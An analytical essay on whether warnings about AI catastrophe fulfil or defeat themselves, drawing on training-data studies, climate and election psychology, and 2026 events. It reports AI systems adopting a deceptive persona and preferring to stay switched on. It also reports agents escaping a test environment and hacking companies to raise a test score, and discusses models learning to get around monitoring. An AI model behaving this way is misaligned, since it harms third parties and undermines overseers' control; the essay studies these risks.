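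It is unclear whether fiction matters more than forecasts. There is far more fiction, but when Tice and colleagues added stories about good AI systems to training data (including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion), the stories were much less effective than documents about specific dilemmas. One possible reason is that most of a story's text is plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories worked better, but it used more capable models and wrote the stories to match the character it wanted.

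Text about a particular model might matter more than its volume suggests. Transformer reports that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because it had trained on the transcripts. Anthropic needed extra measures to stop this. Nobody had planted the transcripts to test the hypothesis, so this case is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But the transcripts showed in detail how an AI deceived people, and declarations that AI catastrophe is unstoppable usually don't.

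*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's worry that the problem of models learning bad behavior from writing about AI may become far worse once they begin to think of themselves as superhuman AI, because people have written much more negatively about that kind of AI. Models can draw on many accounts of helpful chatbots but few reassuring accounts of superintelligence. Nobody has tested this on a superhuman system.

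Models might also learn the same behaviour without any predictions. Turner's essay discusses a method for estimating which training texts most influenced a model's output. For an answer in which a model preferred to stay switched on, the top result was a script about HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen noted in a comment that the second was about an exhausted man facing a snake, so models can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people. Rewards may also teach it, since an AI that stays switched on can complete more tasks. In that case, the predictions would be true without being self-fulfilling.

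### Can a language model take part in a prophecy?

Merton's definition requires a false belief that people act on, and Soros's reflexivity requires participants who think. People disagree about whether a language model acts on beliefs or thinks. The Next Web (2026) offers a reading of the blackmail as simple pattern-matching, in which Claude continued a familiar kind of story without necessarily having any goals.

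The definitions can apply even if models believe nothing, because the people who write about AI have beliefs. In Biggs's sequence, a writer believes that AI will be deceptive and so publishes a prediction, which becomes training data and makes a model deceptive. The writer makes the mistake about causes that Biggs requires if they then take the model's behaviour as proof of foresight. A novelist who invents a murderous computer, however, may not believe that real computers will become murderous. If novels are the main cause of a model's behaviour, the process doesn't start with a false belief, and Merton's term doesn't really fit.

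Soros's feedback loop can also run through people. For example, researchers publish transcripts of a deceptive model, a later model imitates the transcripts, and the researchers revise their views and publish a report on the imitation too. The researchers are the thinking participants in this loop, whether or not the model also counts as one.

### Changing the data or changing the conversation

Filtering out frightening text about AI might also remove knowledge that models need. Raemon, another commenter on Turner's essay, wants to use slightly superhuman AI to help align much stronger systems, and doesn't see how that AI could help without understanding what might go wrong. Raemon also expects a sufficiently capable AI to rediscover deception by itself. Turner replies that the aim isn't to keep models ignorant. Developers could change how much weight a model gives to stories of AI treachery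 without hiding them, just as training a model on more mathematics than code doesn't hide code from it.

There is a better case for removing descriptions of the methods researchers use to catch misbehaving models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, told Transformer that a model trained without these descriptions would have to work out for itself how to get around security, and might make mistakes that people notice.

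Developers can also label stories of harmful AI as bad examples, or add accounts of AI behaving well. Adding good accounts seems the most promising option, because it worked even when the frightening text was left in. In tests by Tice and colleagues, a model with both good accounts and filtering chose the misaligned answer 7% of the time after later training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9% for a model with good accounts alone. However, the good accounts lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

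If developers can fix the problem this way, people have little reason to stop discussing the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, urged Turner to say that the intervention should be in the AI systems, not in what people say about them. Turner first answered that this was an empirical question, since public discussion would do some harm if the effect were strong and most developers ignored it, but he later added a disclaimer much like the one Kokotajlo wanted. In the same discussion, Martin Randall noted that if human writing can produce misaligned AI, people need to know, and they can't find out unless somebody talks about misaligned AI.

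*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests withholding risks that are new, far from obvious or especially horrific. It would keep most discussion public, because secrecy would cut off independent researchers and lose the benefit of many people comparing ideas. Extinction is horrific, but people have been writing about AI causing it for decades, so leaving it out of one more essay would not hide the idea from a model.

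## Whether hopelessness reduces effort

Predictions that nobody can control AI reach people as well as language models, and a common complaint about them is that they make people give up. For a declaration of lost control to fulfil itself this way, four things have to be true:

1. People believe the declaration.
2. Believing it lowers their perceived efficacy, which is their belief that an action is within their reach and would work.
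3. Because they feel less able to help, they do less.
4. The effort they withhold would have made a difference.

It can be partly true that researchers believe a declaration, that believing it makes them feel less able to help, and that feeling this way makes them work less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of AI safety researchers believe a declaration, half of these believers feel less able to help, and that half cuts its work by a fifth. Total effort then falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. This drop would lead to catastrophe only if the lost 3% included something that the remaining work couldn't replace.

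### The "Death with Dignity" post

The clearest case is "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, or even try very hard. He thought that no existing line of research would work in time, and that if the more careful companies held back, another company would destroy the world about a year later.

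In one passage, Yudkowsky imagined a researcher warning managers that their AI system might be planning to deceive them. The managers carry on because, they say, rivals are close behind, the evidence isn't certain, and nobody can do anything if the gloomy prophecies are true. Yudkowsky had therefore already described how belief in futility could help cause the catastrophe, though it is only one of several excuses in his story.

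He did not tell his readers to stop working. He worried that they would lose heart if doubling humanity's chance of survival only took it "from 0% to 0%", and he proposed keeping score differently, in log odds. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds in bits are

log₂(p / (1 − p))

Yudkowsky would count each doubling of the odds of survival as one bit of "dignity". Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, which almost exactly doubles them. Raising it from 33.3% to 50% also doubles the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1. The first change adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival, while the second adds almost 17 points.

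Measuring progress in log odds makes some sense because small gains can build on one another. Ten doublings would take the odds of survival from 1 to 999 up to 1,024 to 999, a 51% chance. Yudkowsky agreed that enough doublings would mean that humanity survived, but he told readers not to get their hopes up. The scale cannot represent a chance of exactly zero, whose log odds are minus infinity, so anyone who uses it must think that catastrophe is nearly certain rather than certain.

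Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to read "dignity" as a reason not to fight a hopeless battle, but he also wrote that he was now "trying a little less hard". He had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because he thought effort mattered more then, and he had partly burned himself out. This is first-hand evidence that a person who declares a cause nearly lost may do less for it, though exhaustion would explain his reduced effort about as well.

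The post's April Fools' Day date made it harder to know how seriously to take it. In the closing questions and answers, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" before hinting that it isn't. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes, and added that MIRI's staff did not all share his pessimism. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

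### How readers and MIRI responded

Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that, on an emotional level, the new goal was "tantamount to giving up". Jeffrey Ladish, another writer on AI risk, made a similar objection in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Ladish agreed with the strategy and disliked only its name, which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

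In the comments, Ladish said a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but did not know how large it was. The researcher was complaining about a long run of discouraging remarks, not just one post.

Other readers had the opposite reaction. One wrote that the post, together with a report on an alignment strategy they considered unworkable, had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". Apparently the same person then planned to spend four days on it and expected it to remain a hobby. Another reader decided they could no longer leave the problem to the experts.

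By 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, or at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI still thought such efforts would very probably fail, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less promising.

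Hopelessness about alignment research reduced MIRI's commitment to it but didn't stop MIRI from doing other work. The reduced commitment would be a loss if the research would have succeeded. One critic of MIRI's new strategy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

Yudkowsky's post about dignity probably had little to do with the change at MIRI. More than a year earlier, in December 2020, MIRI had announced that its main research programme had "largely failed". It said it later turned to policy because the public became unexpectedly interested in AI risk after ChatGPT. An article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in 2023 was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

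Anecdotes like these prove little. A reader who had given up had no reason to leave a comment, and someone who announced a new start might have lost interest by May. Nobody knows what any of these people would have done if Yudkowsky had not posted.

### LeCun's and Chollet's charge

In 2023 two AI researchers, Yann LeCun of Meta and François Chollet of Google, argued publicly that hopelessness about AI makes people give up. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". He was reacting to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Members of the chat group described months of grief, and one had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating.

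The messages are good evidence of distress, but they come from people who had joined a campaign and so probably hadn't given up. Distress and effort can go together. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* found that climate activists and volunteers were more distressed about the climate at the start. Six months later their distress had increased, but so had their hope and wellbeing.

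LeCun also complained that a small number of radicals with rich donors had a major influence on policymakers. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that pessimists give up. Perhaps most pessimists give up while a few work very hard, but in that case total effort could rise or fall.

Chollet had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. (Others had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich.) People who stop saving for the first reason probably do believe the prediction, but this isn't evidence that they do less to prevent a catastrophe. They might spend the money on campaigning to prevent one.

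### Believing a forecast and feeling powerless

People often discount confident forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. When the forecast gave the participants' preferred candidate an 87% chance of winning, they put the chance at about 70% on average. Some seem to have confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote, and others may have remembered how badly many forecasters did in 2016. If people treat forecasts about AI the same way, many who hear that catastrophe is certain will conclude only that it is likely.

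Others will reject the message. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult. The brother does nothing about AI risk because he doesn't accept that there is a danger, not because he feels hopeless, so telling him that there is still time would not help.

Some people accept both that a threat is grave and that nothing can be done about it. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted older people in England by their answers to questions about climate change and classed 11.1% as "risk-aware but fatalistic". About 62% were engaged with the risk to some degree without being fatalistic, and 5.8% were dismissive. There seems to be no similar estimate for AI.

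People who expect a catastrophe can still differ in what they think they can do about it. A programmer might consider their own research useless but still think a treaty would work, as MIRI's leaders more or less did. Measuring progress in log odds of survival is meant to help people keep feeling effective despite bad news, because when survival is unlikely, a small increase in its probability can still count as a whole bit. Ladish objected that the word "dying" would undo this benefit for many people.

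Psychologists who study frightening messages distinguish between how serious people think a threat is and whether they think they can do anything about it. A common view is that fear helps when the message also offers a response that people believe in. Without one, people may avoid the subject to cope with their fear. Mayer and Smith (2019) similarly argue in *Unstoppable climate change?* that believing climate change is unstoppable may keep even worried people from acting. Declaring that control is already lost is an extreme case, because it frightens people and rules out any response.

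People might also make peace with a future they think they can't avoid, perhaps by deciding it won't be so bad. An engineer who first thinks "someone will build it anyway" may come to think that building it is good. People like this would do less to prevent a catastrophe because they see less danger, as well as because they feel powerless. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it for AI.

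### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections are a useful comparison because researchers can measure whether people make an effort after hearing that the result is almost certain. Westwood and colleagues start from a formula that two political scientists, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, published in 1968. A person should vote if

pb + d > c

where p is the chance that their vote decides the election, b is the benefit to them if their side wins, c is the cost of voting, and d is the value they place on voting for its own sake, such as a sense of civic duty.

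The formula also fits work on AI safety. A declaration that catastrophe is unstoppable implies that p is zero, which leaves only d to outweigh the cost. Yudkowsky's appeal to dignity can be understood as an attempt to increase d, because it gives people a reason to keep working that doesn't depend on winning.

To measure behaviour, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined a team. Voting for the team cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random.

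Players voted less often when their forecast chance of winning was further from 50%. A 20-point difference reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 40-point difference reduced it by 6.9. If the same trend continues to a 1% chance of winning, the reduction would be about eight points. The researchers found no evidence that a hopeless forecast discouraged voting more than a reassuring one. If that holds for AI, telling people everything will be fine could reduce their effort about as much as telling them they are doomed.

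The players did not seem to work out their chance of casting the deciding vote. Winning rather than losing was worth $4, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if that chance was above 25%. When the researchers told 238 other players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members, the size made no detectable difference. The players apparently relied on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. Arguments that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth a lot of work may therefore fail to persuade people, even if the arithmetic is right, because people who hear "0.1%" may treat it as no chance at all.

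A game with $2 prizes is very different from a real election, and even more different from a global catastrophe. In the Senate experiment, about 93% of participants said they would vote whatever forecast they saw, perhaps because saying so takes no effort. Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also cite field experiments in which telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people reached, while postcards had no detectable effect. In a statistics blog discussion, *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021), one contributor expects polls to influence voters in many ways in a crowded primary, but not much in a general election between two opposing parties.

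### Climate fatalism and gloomy messages

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI because the threat is global and each person's contribution is tiny. Mayer and Smith analysed two international surveys together covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay.

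This is the most direct evidence about the futility claim, and it fits the demobilization argument's prediction. But the surveys measured beliefs and behaviour without changing either, so they can't show which caused the other. Fatalism may stop people from acting, or people who don't want to pay may take comfort in thinking that paying is useless. Biggs was similarly unsure whether racist beliefs caused discrimination or excused it.

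Experiments can test whether hopelessness reduces effort or is only an excuse for inaction. In the largest one, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the messages was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change. Afterwards, participants could agree to share climate information on social media, and could plant up to eight real trees by completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task.

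The gloomy message increased willingness to share on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it also seemed to reduce tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They also note that the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete, so people who had already spent more time on the survey may just have wanted to finish.

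In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) used a task in which making an effort took no longer than resting. They gave 3,055 participants from six of the countries a series of choices between resting for ten seconds and spending the same ten seconds clicking boxes to earn money for charity. An exercise that made climate change feel closer to home, which had seemed to reduce tree planting in the earlier result, consistently increased effort for a climate charity. This suggests that time explained at least some of the earlier result. There was weaker evidence that the gloomy message raised effort, but the message doesn't seem to have made people helpless.

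Smaller experiments also found no evidence that gloom motivates people. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* found that people who read about the costs of inaction were no more willing to do a tedious task for the environment than people who read neutral information. In the combined data from all the paper's studies, they were slightly less willing.

In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults a mix of ordinary and doom-laden climate headlines. For each extra point that participants gave the doom headlines for manipulativeness, on a seven-point scale, their intention to act was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that communicators should reconsider using doom to mobilize people.

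The study's own experiment gives a reason to doubt that seeing the doom headlines as manipulative made people less willing to act. Half of the participants first watched a video about emotional manipulation in the news, which raised the headlines' average manipulativeness score from 4.40 to 5.34. If seeing manipulation reduced willingness to act, average intentions should have fallen by about 0.12 points, but they were 3.32 with the video and 3.28 without it. Politics may explain part of the original link, since right-leaning participants found all the climate headlines more manipulative.

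None of these experiments tested a declaration that climate change is unstoppable. The gloomy messages described terrible consequences, which is the danger claim, but did not say that action was futile, though readers may have inferred it. The surveys measured belief in futility but could not show its effects. Testing the demobilization argument would require an experiment on fatalism rather than fear.

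Confident predictions about the result of such an experiment would be somewhat suspect. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a related study in which behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how the 11 interventions would affect tree planting. Neither group did better than simple rules such as assuming that no intervention would have any effect.

### From the public to a few hundred people

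There is little direct evidence on whether hopelessness about AI reduces effort, and there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers told people that an AI catastrophe was inevitable and then measured what they did. In the statistical model in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who think current regulation is not strict enough have a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI is becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for people who think regulation is about right. Of those who want stricter rules, 93.4% support legal requirements for AI. Fear of losing control is therefore associated with wanting governments to do more, which isn't what one would expect if the fear mainly made people give up. But this is only a correlation, and a person can fear that AI is becoming uncontrollable while thinking that a law could prevent it.

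Even a good experiment on the general public might miss the people who matter most. A few hundred researchers, executives and officials probably have more direct influence over whether AI stays under control than millions of voters do. They know more than survey participants, so a dramatic statement should move them less. Many have also built careers and friendships around the work, which gives them reasons to continue whatever the odds. But they hear discouraging arguments every week from colleagues they respect, which could affect them more than the single gloomy page a survey participant reads.

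The effect of people giving up is also harder to predict in a small group than in a large one. If turnout falls by 3% among 100 million voters, the effects on each party may nearly cancel out. If 3% of 300 specialists leave, the nine who go might all be easy to replace, or one of them might have been the only person working on a method that would have succeeded.

Westwood and colleagues mention two cases in which a forecast may have influenced powerful officials. The Obama administration's confidence that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election was reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference. James Comey, the FBI director, was also certain she would win when he told Congress that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. These officials were complacent rather than hopeless, but the cases show how expectations can affect an outcome through a few officials'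 decisions, even without changing any voter's mind.

Discouraged specialists may act rashly instead of giving up. A commenter on Ladish's essay worried that people who think all sensible plans have failed will try reckless ones, and that a few of them could do serious damage even if most readers responded well. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, which is only somewhat reassuring. Measuring effort alone would miss this harm, because a desperate person may be working harder than ever.

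How much lost effort matters also depends on humanity's actual chance of survival. Suppose a research group could double the odds of survival, but its members disband because they think the chance is 0.1%. They believe they are giving up a tenth of a percentage point. If the chance is actually 33%, their work would have raised it to 50%, so they are giving up about 170 times as much as they think.

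## Whether alarm provokes effort that prevents the catastrophe

Predictions of catastrophe might instead frighten people into preventing it, much as Marx's predictions may have helped workers organize against the misery he foresaw. A declaration of lost control would defeat itself this way if:

1. People accept the danger claim.
2. They reject the futility claim, or ignore it.
3. They organize.
4. What they do is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

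Organizing doesn't always help, since some people responded to early warnings about AI by building it. Success is also hard to recognize, because an averted catastrophe looks much like one that was never coming.

### Believing only half of a declaration

A speaker who can convince people that AI will destroy them can often also convince them that nothing will stop it. Suppose you think AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a campaign would cut this by three-tenths, to 14%, a reduction of six percentage points. Then a respected expert declares that catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does. If you believe the expert completely, you will expect the campaign to have no effect. If you give the expert's view and your own equal weight, you will expect it to reduce the risk by three points. The campaign will seem more valuable than before only if you accept the expert's view of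 the danger but still think the campaign would cut the risk by three-tenths, which would now mean a fall of 30 points, from 100% to 70%.

A conditional warning doesn't have this problem. If the expert had said that catastrophe was certain without the campaign and 70% likely with it, even someone who gave the warning half weight would expect the campaign to cut the risk by 18 percentage points.

Accepting half of a declaration can be quite reasonable. An engineer at an AI company knows more than most people about how AI systems misbehave, but probably not about what Congress will do after an election. You can take the engineer's word on the danger and still doubt that governments will never act. This is harder when the engineer says that no method of control would work, because that is the engineer's own subject. (You could still try to stop companies from building the system.)

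### When other people seem to be giving up

People who hear that control is lost may wonder how other listeners will react. If they expect others to give up, they might work harder, like Palacio-Vera's hermits, or give up too, like the trackers. In economic terms, hermits treat other people's efforts as strategic substitutes for their own, while trackers treat them as strategic complements.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), set in Hong Kong, where opponents of Chinese Communist Party rule marched every 1 July. A week before one march, the researchers asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates would, and rewarded accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates actually planned to go. Afterwards the students reported whether they had marched.

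The same fact raises some students' expectations and lowers others', so Cantoni and colleagues looked at the two groups separately because an average over everyone could hide both effects. Students who had guessed too low came to expect a bigger march and were significantly less likely to go than similar students who hadn't heard the figure. Those who had guessed too high came to expect a smaller one and were significantly more likely to go.

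One possible reason is that when a march needs a certain number of people, each student can hope that others will turn up. Another is the risk of a crackdown, which students thought was higher for a bigger march, although they also thought a bigger march was more likely to succeed. A third is that going to a small march may be a better way to show commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they expected had more extreme friends than the other marchers.

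The Hong Kong result is mildly good news for anyone who worries about despair spreading, but the students learned only how many people would march. Someone who hears that leading AI safety researchers have quit also has reason to think the cause is hopeless, because those researchers ought to know. That inference can't explain what happened in Hong Kong, since it would have made students keener to join a popular march. With AI, it might outweigh the urge to step in when others drop out.

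Cantoni and colleagues also expect people to follow one another more in one-off protests that end in a dictator's fall or the movement's defeat than in Hong Kong, where protesters marched every year under a government that still protected basic rights of association. People who think humanity gets only one attempt at controlling superintelligence are describing a situation closer to the one-off protest.

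A later experiment in Germany, reported in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2021), found both patterns. The researchers used Facebook to recruit likely protesters before right-wing protests and left-wing counterprotests in Berlin and Erfurt, and showed each person a randomly chosen high or low official forecast of turnout. A high forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters 0.15 standard deviations less willing to protest, as in Hong Kong. It made left-wing supporters 0.17 standard deviations more willing, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Forecasts of the opposing side's turnout had no detectable effect on either group.

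Hager and colleagues think the left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed the protests more and expected more public approval. Other field experiments have mostly matched the Hong Kong result, with people doing less when they expected others to do more. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, found this among climate protesters, and Hensel, Hermle and colleagues found it among political canvassers.

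For AI, the answer probably depends on the kind of effort. Suppose 40 research groups each have an independent 5% chance of finding a way to control advanced AI, and one success is enough. Each group then raises the overall chance of success by 0.05 × 0.95³⁹, or 0.7 percentage points. If 30 groups give up, each of the remaining 10 adds 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 3.2 points, so each has more reason to continue.

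An agreement to pause is different if a single company can ruin it by cheating. With five companies, if you think each of the other four is 90% likely to comply, there is a 66% chance that they all do and your own restraint matters. If you think each is 50% likely to comply, that chance is 6%. Other people's despair can therefore make research more valuable and restraint less valuable.

### A letter and a resignation

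In 2026, much activity followed warnings about AI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. The letter had 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

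The letter said society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that it was too mild but thought it was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act.

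The letter also gave readers a reason to doubt one version of the futility claim, that rival companies will never cooperate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became substantially more optimistic that humanity would choose wisely, largely because of the letter, and Mowshowitz became more hopeful too. Both had been worried for years, so their reaction may not be typical, but it suggests that a warning signed by enough of the right people can strengthen readers' belief that action could work.

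On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 10 September it had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg compares this with Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026, which had about 1 million in 48 hours.

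Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. That weekend Amodei published his call to slow down, and two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced they were leaving to join the AI safety organization METR. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) credits Coxon with prompting new demands for regulation in Washington.

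Futrelle describes critics of AI who rejected even the claim of danger, dismissing Coxon's post as a publicity stunt for the industry. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's finances. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

### Did anyone say it was unstoppable?

None of these warnings declared that control was already lost. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he ended with an appeal against futility, asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. The American Bazaar quotes Sharma as writing that wisdom must grow with humanity's power "lest we face the consequences", which is also conditional. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products",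 a priority OpenAI could have changed.

In a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Having no plan yet doesn't mean that no plan is possible, and Hubinger continued to work on the problem. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, endorsed Coxon's post and said he worked on safety because he hoped to make extinction less likely.

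The events of 2026 are therefore evidence about conditional warnings. They can't show whether people would have organized after hearing that organizing was useless. Yudkowsky's 2022 post did declare catastrophe unstoppable and produced no comparable organizing, but it appeared on a specialist website before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Even a conditional warning can leave people feeling helpless if it doesn't tell them what to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and so was more likely to create anxiety than change. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The friend evidently hadn't given up, but Coxon's main request was to AI researchers, and the post gave an arts reporter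 very little to do.

### What else could explain the response

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and more senior people had given similar warnings. His post was blunter than Leike's, which may explain some of the difference in views. But a hundredfold difference in views from Sharma's post, only seven months earlier, suggests that something besides the message had changed.

One change was in public opinion about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI. Lichtenberg cites polling from February and March 2026 that shows majority opposition to them for the first time. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about rising electricity prices. By 14 July, two weeks before the open letter, a campaign for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats, according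 to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

Politicians whose voters are angry about electricity bills have a reason to criticize AI companies whether or not AI might kill everyone. This could help explain why American politicians were receptive to Coxon's message. It is a poor explanation for British calls for a treaty on superintelligence, which would not lower Americans' electricity bills.

The summer's incidents are a more serious rival explanation, because much of the response began before Coxon resigned. By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training and that the industry might have to pace AI development. In a letter of 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called the incidents "a warning shot" and urged AI companies to slow down together (New York State Assembly, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,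 said on 7 September that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily. Bernie Sanders, whom Lichtenberg includes in the response to Coxon, had already proposed legislation against superintelligent AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei says that two things convinced him to slow down: the Hugging Face incident and the fact that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He does not list Coxon's post, although as Anthropic's chief executive he had little reason to credit someone who had just accused the company of irresponsibility.

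Events seem to have alarmed people more than prophecies did, but the two are hard to separate because earlier predictions affected how people understood the events. Amodei admits that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. It worried him because he expected a similar swarm of agents to be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who expected AI to change little could have seen the incident as only an embarrassing security failure.

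Coxon's reach may also have been partly luck. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so, as Lichtenberg points out, the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

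A related process, the information cascade, can happen even among careful people. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about a warning, and each hunch is right 60% of the time. The first two people to comment both follow their hunches and endorse it. Your hunch is that the warning is wrong, but two hunches outweigh one, so you endorse it too. The next person sees three endorsements and does the same, even though yours added no information. If the first two people had had the opposite hunch, everyone might have dismissed the same warning.

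Cascades weaken the case that alarm reliably provokes efforts to prevent catastrophe. If a warning's spread depends on early luck, most warnings will fail, as several did before September 2026. A declaration that nothing can be done could also spread this way.

### How much time the delay bought

Talk of regulation doesn't prevent a catastrophe unless it changes what somebody does. The clearest change at an AI company was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is hard to attribute to alarm, though months of public concern may have made slowing down easier to justify.

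Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it postponed dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continued and its rivals didn't have to wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone those capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

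In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Three days is less than 1% of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland projects that continuing this while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait could matter more than the longer pretraining delay because it would apply to every frontier model, each time slowing the research that leads to the next one.

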